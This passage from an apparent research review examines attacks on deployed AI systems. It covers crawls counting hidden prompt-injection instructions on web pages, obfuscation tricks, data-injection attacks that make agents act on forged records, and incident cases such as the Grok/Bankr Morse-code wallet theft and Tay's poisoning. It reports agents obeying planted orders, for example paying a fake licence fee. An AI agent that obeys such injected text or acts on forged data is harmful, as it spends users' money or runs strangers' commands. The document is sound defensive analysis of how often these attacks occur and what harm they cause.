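In tests, logs and surveys, some people beat filters by knowing the subject and guessing well. Contestants rewrote the code of web pages or hid one program inside another, phishers blurred logos, and commenters tried different wordings and shared what they learned. The evidence for this kind of evasion is strong because it comes from sources with different weaknesses.

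The test results for calculated attacks differ from the logs and surveys. The Gmail researchers could fool Magika every time, but the logs contained no recognisable case and the survey participants described none. Criminals may not bother with such attacks because simple tricks work well enough. They may usually be unable to carry them out, because so few operators publish the model they use. Or they may be doing it unnoticed, since both logs and surveys are worst at recording attacks that work perfectly.

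The contests and the 2023 survey directly support the first two explanations, which are probably right for most criminals most of the time. No evidence supports the third, but nobody has really looked for any. An operator could look by checking a random sample of the pages that its detector confidently passed. If a sample of 3,000 contained no adversarial examples, the rate among all such pages would very likely be below 0.1 percent. Academic research does not supply the missing evidence. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63 percent tested their methods on images and only 5 percent on malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

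The dispute about gradients matters less to the people a filter protects than to researchers. The Gmail researchers note that an attacker could replace the gradient calculation with random trial and error. Someone who types a password into a fake bank page loses the same money whether its maker blurred the logo by hand or calculated every pixel. The method matters mainly to the operator who has to choose a defence. A model hardened only against tiny calculated changes would probably have done little about the pages with no logo or company name.

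## Instructions hidden in web pages for AI agents: crawls and trials

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An agent that mistakenly follows them may pay a bill or run a program, whereas a spam filter's mistake just lets a bad message through. Many of these instructions are on public web pages, so researchers can search for them in a way that isn't possible with private email.

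### Why a model may take orders from a page

An agent works in a loop. Its software gives a language model the developer's rules and the user's request, and the model chooses a step, such as opening a web page. The software adds the page's text to the model's existing input, and the model chooses the next step based on all of it.

A language model can't reliably keep commands and data apart, as ordinary software does. Developers mark which text came from the user and which came from a web page, and they train models to give the user's instructions priority. But the model respects these marks only because it was trained to, and sometimes it doesn't respect them, since an instruction on a page looks much like the instructions it was trained to follow.

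The damage depends on what the agent can do. A program that only summarises pages can give its user a silly or misleading summary. An agent with a saved payment card can spend money, and a coding agent can delete files or run a stranger's program on its user's computer.

### A billion addresses searched for known phrases

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of hidden instructions, such as different ways of telling an AI to ignore its earlier instructions.

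Tutorials and news stories quote the same phrases, so a match is not necessarily an attack. The researchers grouped similar matches, judged the groups by their context, and checked the remaining cases one by one. They accepted all matches in response headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and browsers don't display, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI system. They were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

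Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the search, about 1 in 87,000. A site operator can add the same line to thousands of pages at once, so the number of sites is a better guide to how many people do this than the number of pages. Site operators had placed 80.6 percent of the instructions on their own sites. People who post job advertisements and other listings on someone else's site had placed 17.6 percent. Commenters and other users had placed the remaining 1.8 percent, on 127 pages.

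An agent reading a respectable site is therefore unlikely to encounter an instruction that a stranger left in the comments, at least if the instruction uses familiar wording. But a criminal who builds a fake site is also its operator, so the 80.6 percent figure does not show that the operators meant well.

To find more examples, the researchers used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. They then sorted the instances by apparent purpose, and some fitted more than one:

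| Apparent purpose | Instances | What a typical instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Random numbers instead of an answer |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | No use of the page for training |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | A telltale phrase in a job application |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | Some unrelated task |
| Promoting a person, product or page | 1,521 | Only positive reviews |
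| Stealing data | 13 | Secret keys |

Nearly all of the instructions in the first group are requests for nonsense, though 157 instances contain commands that would, for example, delete files or a database. The first two groups can be hard to tell apart, because some requests for random numbers come with an objection to AI training, and the site's operator may just want crawlers to go away.

Most people who put these instructions in web pages seem to have copied them from somewhere. 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instances, and the most common one, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. A filter that recognised those templates would catch nearly everything in this collection, but it would not catch reworded versions. The instructions also stay up for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an instruction then.

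### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search could miss instructions in other languages, in images, behind a login, or in wording their list didn't include. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Some attackers already hide instructions in ways that a search for exact phrases would miss. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contains 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Some split an instruction across several parts of the page or swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. Others encode the text or have a script assemble it after the page loads. A model may still piece the instruction together.

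The researchers report that 99 percent of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task outright. Many of the phrases on their list do the same, so the figure is little evidence of how common gentler approaches are. For example, a page that falsely states that experts prefer its product may mislead an agent without giving it an order.

Having a language model read all billion pages in full would cost too much, but having it read a sample would be feasible. If subtle instructions were as common as the blunt ones, a random sample of 375,000 pages would contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. People would have to check the results, because the instructions could fool the model.

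### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions, took a page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read all the answers.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
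| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed the hidden instructions most often, 8 percent of the time. Larger and commercial models followed them 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the time in plain text, and almost never in some other formats. This is probably because HTML and snapshots preserve signs that an instruction is out of place, such as its being in a code comment or a line of invisible text, while in plain text it may look like any other sentence.

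Some of the low rates reflect the many trials that ended without an answer because the raw page was too long for the model to read. But leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.4 percent, and snapshots did equally well with few failures. The page's structure therefore probably does help.

The 3.9 percent rate at which models obeyed instructions in plain text may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes comments and headers, where many of the instructions in the collection sit. If that happened here, some of these trials contained no instruction, and the rate for the trials that did contain one was higher than 3.9 percent.

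The two commercial models, one of them GPT-5.4, pointed out the instruction in 25.1 percent of trials and obeyed it in 0.6 percent. In six trials across all the models, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

Combining the crawl with the trials gives a rough estimate of the risk from ordinary browsing. With 8 affected pages per million and a 3.9 percent chance of obeying, an agent reading random pages would obey about once in 3 million pages, usually with a nonsensical result. But agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker can push a page up the search results for a question that agents often have to answer. A summarising test also doesn't show whether a model that obeys would go on to spend money or delete files.

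### Reports from Google and security companies

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people check the outcome. Most matches were again educational. The rest included pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away, such as a link to a page that never finishes loading.

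The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts. A rise from 50 cases to 66 could well be chance. A rise from 5,000 to 6,600 would be too large for chance, though it might come from a single operator with many pages. Google found little sophistication in the attacks and no sign that criminals were using recent research methods on a large scale.

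Unit 42 classifies 14.2 percent of the attempts in its data as efforts to destroy data, whereas destructive commands make up about 1 percent of the Khodayari collection. Both figures may be right, because Unit 42's data come from Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring, which probably covers more suspicious sites than a general crawl does. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages are based on.

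Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One is meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and another is meant to make it delete files. A third tells the agent to credit the site's author by name and mention cows repeatedly. Sewani classifies that one as output hijacking, and a page that requests a poem about corn as a denial-of-service attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* more sensibly calls several of the ten "fairly innocuous". Even the apparent attempt to steal a secret key may be a puzzle, since its text mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

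Sewani did not test whether any agent obeyed these instructions, though a Forcepoint marketing page calls them "working attacks". He takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a popular joke would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

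Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, another security company, all sell protection against this threat, and their reports describe how their own products detect it. The reports name the sites, so anyone can check the examples, but the companies have a reason to present pranks as serious attacks and little reason to show how rare the pages are. The reports also overlap, so adding up their examples would count some attempts twice. Unit 42 described the $5,000 page a month before Forcepoint did, and one site selling running shoes is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

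Unlike the other company reports, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, includes a test of what agents would do. Zscaler had found a fake page for a software library, with hidden text saying that a $3 licence key would fix an error. It built an agent with a web browser and a way to pay, told it to operate independently, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

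The agent had no spending limit, but a limit probably wouldn't have stopped a $3 payment. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have set the price low to stay below limits and avoid fraud alerts. Requiring the agent to ask the user before every payment would hinder the attack more than a spending limit.

Small payments can make an attack profitable if enough agents can pay. With 4 of 26 models paying $3, and all the models equally common, each visit by an agent that can pay earns the attacker about 46 cents on average. A site that costs $10 to set up would break even after 22 such visits, or after about 22,000 visits if only one visiting agent in a thousand can pay. The attack becomes more profitable as people give their agents access to money, even if attackers learn nothing new.

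Zscaler's other example was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. When the agent also had the genuine site's page, none of the 26 models accepted the copy. Without that page, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. Checking a site against a reliable reference would be an easy precaution for an agent that handles money.

### False data instead of false orders

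Developers have trained models to distrust instructions in the material they read. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker can give the agent false facts to work with instead of instructions.

An agent may read an inbox as a list of records, each with a sender and a message. The sender field is fairly trustworthy because the mail service fills it in, but anyone can write the message. An attacker can write a message that looks like the end of one record followed by the start of another, apparently from the user's colleague. An ordinary program would apply strict rules and treat this as one email, but a language model relies on how the text looks and may treat it as two. The agent then does what the user asked, but with a forged email in the list.

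Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on commercial products. In Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, a fake product review could make the agent press "Buy Now" while trying to open more reviews. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and proposed running the stranger's command. They also accepted a record of a code check that had never taken place.

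The coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command, but the explanation they show is based on the false information, so the request looks routine. Claude in Chrome also asked before clicking, but didn't say which button it would press.

In 157 test cases on six models, false data fooled the models 31 to 43 percent of the time in structured records such as emails, and 33 to 100 percent of the time in web-page data. The researchers then tested complete agents built on GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, false instructions succeeded in 0.2 percent of 935 attempts, and false data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108 attempts.

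That gap probably overstates the difference between the two methods, because the orders came from a public test set that developers could have prepared for, while the false-data attacks were new. The difference is still too large to ignore, and existing detectors don't eliminate it. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a program that screens text for injected orders, flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks. A search of the web for suspicious commands would also miss them, because they use false data instead of commands.

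Other defences worked better, at a price:

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where all data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Random labels help because an attacker who cannot guess the label has trouble forging a convincing record. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas resisted the "Buy Now" attack because it gives each button a random code, while the other browsing agents number theirs in order.

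Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and one task in a thousand meets an attack. By the break-even reasoning in the second section, random labels are then worth using if a successful attack costs more than about $160. Strict tracking is worth using, compared with no defence, only if a successful attack costs more than about $1,000. An unwanted purchase will often cost less than either amount. An attacker's program on a company's computer could easily cost more than both, especially if the company passes the infected software on to customers.

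The attack works only if the attacker knows the format in which the agent stores its data, though Choi and colleagues recovered it even for cloud services. They informed the companies before publishing. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that he knew of no released or planned fix.

### Training agents to resist

Developers commonly harden an agent by attacking it with automated tools and training it on the attacks that work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study that found a weakness in this approach. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two attack tools on a small open model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar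 attacks. At their most effective, those attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller collection.

With only 40 tasks, that gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that a tool that finds one good trick keeps rewording it, so the agent may learn only a few lessons from thousands of attacks.

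The researchers built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on a set of 40 tasks. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the same tasks. The 10 percent figure is not a forecast for everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that were known weak spots. The lower figure isn't a forecast either, because an attacker can rehearse on his own copy of an agent before putting anything on a web page.

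Checking actions against the user's request may also do little against false data. Choi and colleagues tested a separate checker based on a similar idea, and it let through 94 of their 108 attacks without a warning. Pressing a button to read more reviews fits a request to summarise reviews, and the checker relied on the same false information as the agent about which button that was.

These results come from small models and from commercial models released in 2025. They don't show how well the leading agents of late 2026 resist either kind of attack.

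### The missing evidence of losses

A crawl cannot reveal losses, because it records a page's contents, not which agents read it or what they did next. Zscaler had a better chance of finding losses, since cryptocurrency payments are public. The wallet on the fake library page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for. Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet in earlier schemes.

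An agent may still have paid, because the page also accepted cards, and card payments leave no public record. The page showed the same fee to human visitors, so even a matching payment might have come from a person.

Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) has an AI-written summary that says the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report shows none. Someone compiling statistics from such summaries would record sandbox tests as actual thefts.

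The other reports don't identify any victims either. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which hidden instructions got past an ad checker in actual use, and The Hacker News found no public report of criminals using false data. Cases with known victims come from incident reports.

Unit 42 and Zscaler found checkout links in several of these pages. The companies that process the payments could look for the missing evidence by checking those accounts for many small, identical charges. Users are unlikely to provide it, since few would notice a $3 software fee on a card that their agent uses every day.

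## Case reports and incident databases: who has been harmed

Four tests help to decide whether a case report describes realised harm from an attack on an AI system: whether the system was in real use, whether somebody acted with hostility or recklessness, whether anyone suffered harm, and whether the attack caused that harm. The hidden payment instructions that Zscaler found on web pages fail the third test, because nobody has shown that a real agent paid.

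A case can also involve real harm without an attack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an AI agent exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, to his colleagues because several agents shared one cloud computer. Mac lost some privacy, but the case fails the second question because there was no known attacker.

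### Six reasons to doubt a "real-world" attack

Before recommending which companies need robust models, Raff and colleagues checked how many supposedly real attacks deserve the name. They started from the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases without a second detailed source and cases in which people had used no automated method, then added some well-known papers that call their attacks practical. That left eight cases, which they compared with six reasons for doubt:

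- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not give a real attacker what he wants.
- The defender could largely prevent it with ordinary measures outside machine learning.
- The attack took place in a laboratory, on prepared data, and ignored the rest of the system.
- Academics carried it out without malice, even if they attacked a real product.
- Outsiders reported the flaw to the owner, who fixed it, and criminals may never have used it.

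The middle column below gives their verdicts. The last column applies the third and fourth of the questions above.

| Case | Reasons for doubt | Known victim of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evading Cylance's antivirus program | Reported and fixed | None |
| Evading Proofpoint's mail filter | Goal not reached; reported and fixed | None |
| Exposed data and code of a face-recognition service | Reported and fixed | None |
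| Copying a translation service | Goal not reached; laboratory only; no malice | None |
| Hiding from face recognition with a patch on a hat | Easier way; goal not reached; laboratory only | None |
| Fooling a voice-recognition check | Goal not reached; ordinary measures; laboratory only | None |
| False invoices at a Chinese tax authority | Ordinary measures | Yes |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | No clear loss |

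Most of the doubts are well founded. The researchers who copied the translation service did so for only one pair of languages. The service handles more than 100 languages, so a thief who wanted the whole product would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and might as well build a new one. The patch on the hat is so conspicuous that a guard would suspect the wearer of hiding something.

But the list does not measure harm to victims. The only case with no reason for doubt is the 2011 search dispute, in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its results. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described, and Google's market share hardly changed. The only case with a clear victim is the tax fraud, which Raff and colleagues mark down because fingerprints or in-person registration would have made it much harder. That is a good argument against buying a robust model, but the fraud still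 took place.

### False invoices and moving faces

In Shanghai, two people surnamed Wu and Zhou got past the face-recognition check on a government tax platform and issued false invoices. According to prosecutors cited in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the pair had operated since 2018. They used illegally obtained high-definition photographs of other people and an app that turned each one into a video of a face nodding, blinking and opening its mouth. A special phone then sent the platform the video instead of a live picture from its camera.

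The liveness check failed, but the face comparison may have worked correctly, since the face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the pair were using.

This case has the best evidence of any here because it ended in convictions. SHINE's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, which also relies on the prosecutors, reports that the two went to prison and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800).

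The size of the loss is much less certain. Raff and colleagues write that the fraudsters obtained $77 million, but the prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, is the value of the false invoices, not the money taken. The Star's *Report Chinese government run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) says only that the group made "millions of yuan". The state's loss depends on how people used the invoices. If businesses avoided tax worth 10 percent of the invoices' value, the state lost about $7.6 million, a tenth of Raff and colleagues' figure.

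The people whose photographs the pair used are victims too, although the theft came before the attack on the AI system. They are bystanders as the first section defines the term, and some may never have learned that a fraudster had used their faces.

Other criminals sold this method as a service. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a man named only as Zheng, whose businesses "Check Head" and "Pass Face" turned customers' photographs into moving faces to get into bank and payment accounts. Photographs matched to identity-card numbers cost around 15 to 20 yuan, or $2 to $3. If a photograph were the only expense, a criminal who succeeded once in a hundred attempts would profit if that account held more than about 2,000 yuan. Zheng's confession is good evidence that this trade existed, but it doesn't establish how much the account holders lost.

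### The wallet linked to Grok

In May 2026, someone used two AI systems, Grok and an agent run by the trading service Bankr, to take cryptocurrency worth about $200,000. Bankr accepts orders in plain language from posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every account that deals with its agent, and it had created one for Grok.

*Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, an article on the Russian-language news site The Insider, reports that the attacker posted a message in Morse code and had Grok decode it. Grok's public reply contained an order to transfer 3 billion units of a token called DRB. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and carried it out. The attacker prompted Grok directly, but the attack on Bankr's agent was an indirect prompt injection, because the order arrived in text that another system had written.

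The transfer also required a membership pass, which gave Grok's wallet wider rights. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says the attacker sent the pass to the wallet, but The Insider says he discovered it there. If he sent it, he planned the theft in at least two steps, which makes a prank less likely. Attack of the Fanboy also reports that he sold the tokens and deleted his account.

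The case passes all four questions. The evidence for the cause is unusually good because the exchange took place in public posts, the transfer is on a public blockchain, and Bankr's developer confirmed what happened. The dollar figure is less certain, because selling 3 billion units of a minor token can itself push the price down.

The developer said that 80 percent of the money had been returned, leaving a loss of about $40,000. He suggested that the attacker might keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw, subject to discussion with DRB holders. It is unclear who bore this loss. According to the developer, the wallet belongs to whoever controls Grok's account on X, and staff at Bankr and xAI do not control it.

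An ordinary software mistake made the theft possible. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr left that rule out of the newest version. After the theft, Bankr again blocked commands from Grok's replies.

### Tay and the people who taught it

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the messages people sent it. Some users taught it to post racist remarks, and the company faced a public backlash. Raff and colleagues mention Tay in their introduction but leave it out of their eight cases because the users did everything by hand.

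Excluding Tay makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but a study of harm should include it. Tay was in real use, and people deliberately fed it material that changed what it learned, which is data poisoning. Its posts were public, so nobody disputes what it wrote. The attack harmed Microsoft's reputation and the people who had to read racist abuse. The users' motives probably varied: some may have wanted to spread racism, and others may have wanted to see what would happen, which would be reckless use.

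Microsoft could have prevented much of the harm from Tay without making the model robust to attack. Tay updated itself from live Twitter data with no human approval, and Raff and colleagues argue that reviewing the incoming data and each new version would have been a small burden compared with the damage.

They also describe as an attack the case in which Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. The newspaper report they cite calls it a mistake by Google, and there is no sign that anyone altered the pictures. The failure was serious and hurt people, but like the leak of Shane Mac's bank data, it involved no attacker. If careful researchers can confuse such failures with attacks, volunteers who sort press reports for a database will sometimes do so too.

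### Fourteen wallets and a disputed cause

On May 19, 2026, about two weeks after the theft through Grok, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on its platform. It halted all transactions and promised to refund every loss. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) names one victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, who lost his wallet's Ether, a cryptocurrency.

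There is little doubt that users were harmed, but the reported amounts are hard to reconcile. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the total loss at $170,000 or more. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If both figures are right and the total was close to the minimum, the other 13 wallets lost an average of only about $1,500 each. Three addresses that a security specialist linked to the attacker held $440,000, but some of that may have come from other thefts.

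The cause of the theft is unclear. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, thought that the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent, but his post quotes the agent's own explanation. A language model can write a plausible account of a theft without access to the facts, so that explanation adds almost nothing to the evidence. The Merkle mentions commands hidden in Morse code, but this detail may come from the earlier theft.

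Allred saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account and suspected instead that the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malicious software. That advice is consistent with stolen keys, but it would be a sensible precaution in any case.

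If the attacker stole the keys, this was ordinary theft from a company that happens to use AI. The case passes the first three questions, but the fourth is still unanswered.

### Flaws that researchers found first

Cylance's 2019 antivirus program often appears in lists of real attacks. It combined a trained detector with a list of approved software to avoid blocking harmless programs. Researchers used a copy of the product to work out what was on the list, then added pieces of approved software to malicious files, and the detector passed them as safe. Spammers had used a similar trick years earlier, padding their messages with innocent words.

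Raff and colleagues consider Cylance one of the few cases in which a robust model is necessary, because anyone could buy the program and study it at home. Proofpoint was less exposed. Researchers imitated its filter using data that the product placed in emails, as the first section described, but other parts of the product were still an obstacle to attackers.

Neither case has a known victim, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, particularly for Cylance. A customer whose computer was infected would have had no reason to suspect this trick rather than one of the many others.

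Researchers continue to find flaws of this kind in AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations that appeared within about ten days in July. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other extension installed in the same browser could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. This would happen silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. A criminal would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. A list of incidents that included these four demonstrations would be counting attacks that had no victims.

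### Reports, incidents and search terms

The best-known incident database is the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers contribute reports of harm involving AI. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched its more than 1,600 reports and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The low numbers are consistent with their view that calculated attacks are rare outside research, but are weak evidence for it because journalists seldom use those terms. The two newspaper headlines about the Shanghai fraud use the word "hacked". The Star's article does contain the word "evasion", but only in a remark about tax evasion, so a search for that term could find the case by coincidence.

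The database also counts reports separately from incidents. By March 2026 it had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to a tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). That is about four reports per incident, and a famous case may have dozens. The six results from 2022 could therefore describe anywhere from one to six attacks. Growth in the number of reports also partly reflects how much newspapers write about AI.

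The database accepts allegations and near misses, so not all of its 1,366 incidents involved realised harm. Researchers also cannot simply filter for hostile incidents. The database has an optional field for an attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in such fields inconsistently, and most entries contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and the people affected.

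One classification scheme used with the database, from the research centre CSET, has stricter criteria for harm. It requires someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the event. These requirements resemble the four questions at the start of this section but do not include hostility. The leak of Shane Mac's bank data would probably meet them.

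Other collections have different gaps. The AI Vulnerability Database displayed 40 weaknesses and 10 reports when Krawczyk and colleagues examined it. One of those reports describes a bias that involved no attacker, in which a language model judged neutral sentences about films differently depending on the country they named.

Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 "adversarial attacks" and another of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, both based at least partly on MITRE ATLAS. Raff and colleagues drew on the same catalogue and found research exercises and reported flaws among its cases, so neither figure is a count of victims. Counts of ordinary cyberattacks have a similar problem. Two datasets in the same paper average about 640 and 5,500 incidents a month. They cover different periods, but most of the gap must come from different definitions of an incident.

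### Experts and incident records disagree

A much larger collection, of 6,639 incident records, became available in 2026. OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of software risks, ranks the ten most important risks for products built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tested the experts' ranking, based on votes from about 29 practitioners, against these records. Lambros and Wilson help to lead the OWASP project. Three language models sorted the records into 20 types of risk, and a statistical model then corrected the counts for errors found in a checked sample.

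The two rankings barely agreed. The measure of agreement, in which 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match, was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The largest disagreements included these:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in incident records (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting false entries in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |

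The records can't show that prompt injection causes little harm, because about 95 percent of them come from databases of software vulnerabilities. An entry in these databases normally describes a flaw and how to fix it, and often a researcher found the flaw before anyone exploited it. Lambros and Wilson call these records incidents "that have actually happened", but many of them are hazards by the definitions in the first section.

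Only 342 records come from a collection of AI-related harms and controversies. Many of these describe deepfakes and machine-written disinformation, in which somebody used AI to harm other people rather than attacking an AI system. They help to explain why misinformation ranks second.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks so low because developers know the attack well and defend against it, so fewer successes become public. Misfiling may be another reason. When the models filed a record under prompt injection, they were right 93 percent of the time, but they often confused it with the exposure of a system's hidden instructions. Only 31 percent of the records they filed as exposure of hidden instructions belonged there, so some cases of prompt injection may have been counted in that category instead.

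People also found the sorting difficult. One reviewer, a co-author of the paper, checked 1,200 records and overruled the models on 553. About 38 percent of the checked records belonged to none of the 20 types. When Lambros and Wilson tried the method on 46 AI-agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, it reproduced 26 percent of the labels, or about 12.

The records provide no usable estimate for data poisoning, because nobody could work out what share of real cases they contain. OWASP ranks data poisoning and two other risks by the experts' votes alone. For the remaining seven risks, the votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. This method is reasonable for setting defence priorities, since a new attack may have few public victims at first. But the list is mainly a forecast by practitioners, with a small correction from the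 records, so a high rank is not evidence that people have suffered losses.

### Why victims stay silent

Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. Part of the reason is that the people who could identify an attack are often not the people it harms.

Apruzzese and colleagues give an example in which a criminal gets ransomware past a company's AI-based detector and locks the company's files. If the company pays the ransom, the criminal gets the money. The detector's maker usually loses very little, because its contract protects it from claims for such losses. If the company refuses to pay, the criminal gains nothing, but the company still has to repair its systems, and the detector's maker may earn a fee for helping. The maker is in the best position to find out whether somebody fooled its model, but announcing it would not help its sales.

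A company whose AI system is attacked has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and the risk of inviting more attacks. A bystander may not know that an AI system was involved.

These losses multiply. Suppose that attacks on AI systems harm 100 victims, that 40 of them notice something wrong, that 10 of those make it public, and that someone correctly identifies the attack in 5 of the 10. A perfect database of public reports would then contain 5 cases. If only half as many victims noticed, it would contain 2 or 3, even though the harm was the same. Nobody knows the real shares, so nobody can reliably estimate the number of victims from the number of reports.

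A victim who wants to report an attack may be unable to prove it, because a blurred logo or a wrong answer could be an accident. Apruzzese and colleagues hope that digital forensics, the examination of computer evidence after a crime, will eventually distinguish calculated changes from lucky guesses. Attacks written in ordinary language should be easier to prove if the operator keeps a record of everything its agent read and did. The record matters because the malicious page may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

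Underreporting also skews the known cases toward attacks that outsiders can see. Prosecutors described the Shanghai fraud, a public blockchain recorded the theft through Grok, and Tay embarrassed Microsoft publicly. An attack on a company's private assistant leaves no comparable public trace.

### Harm by kind and by victim

The table sorts the known cases by the kinds of harm and classes of victim from the first section. It includes two earlier cases that rest on allegations: the man with the wigs, and the man said to have trapped Waymo cars in Denver. "None known" doesn't mean no such harm occurred.

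| Kind of harm | Operator | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | None known | None known | None known |
| Financial | Chinese tax authority (amount unknown); US benefit funds (part of an alleged $2.5 million fraud); owner of the Grok wallet (about $40,000 after returns) | Owners of 14 Bankr wallets (cause disputed, refunds promised) | None known |
| Privacy | None known | None known | People whose faces the Shanghai fraudsters used |
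| Reputation | Microsoft, because of Tay | None known | None known |
| False belief | None known | None known | None known |
| Loss of service | Waymo, while cones blocked its cars (alleged) | Bankr's customers, while it halted transactions (cause disputed) | None known |

The six kinds don't include abuse or distress, so they leave out the people Tay insulted. This weakness of the short scheme is a reason to consider longer lists, such as Khan and Prithula's.

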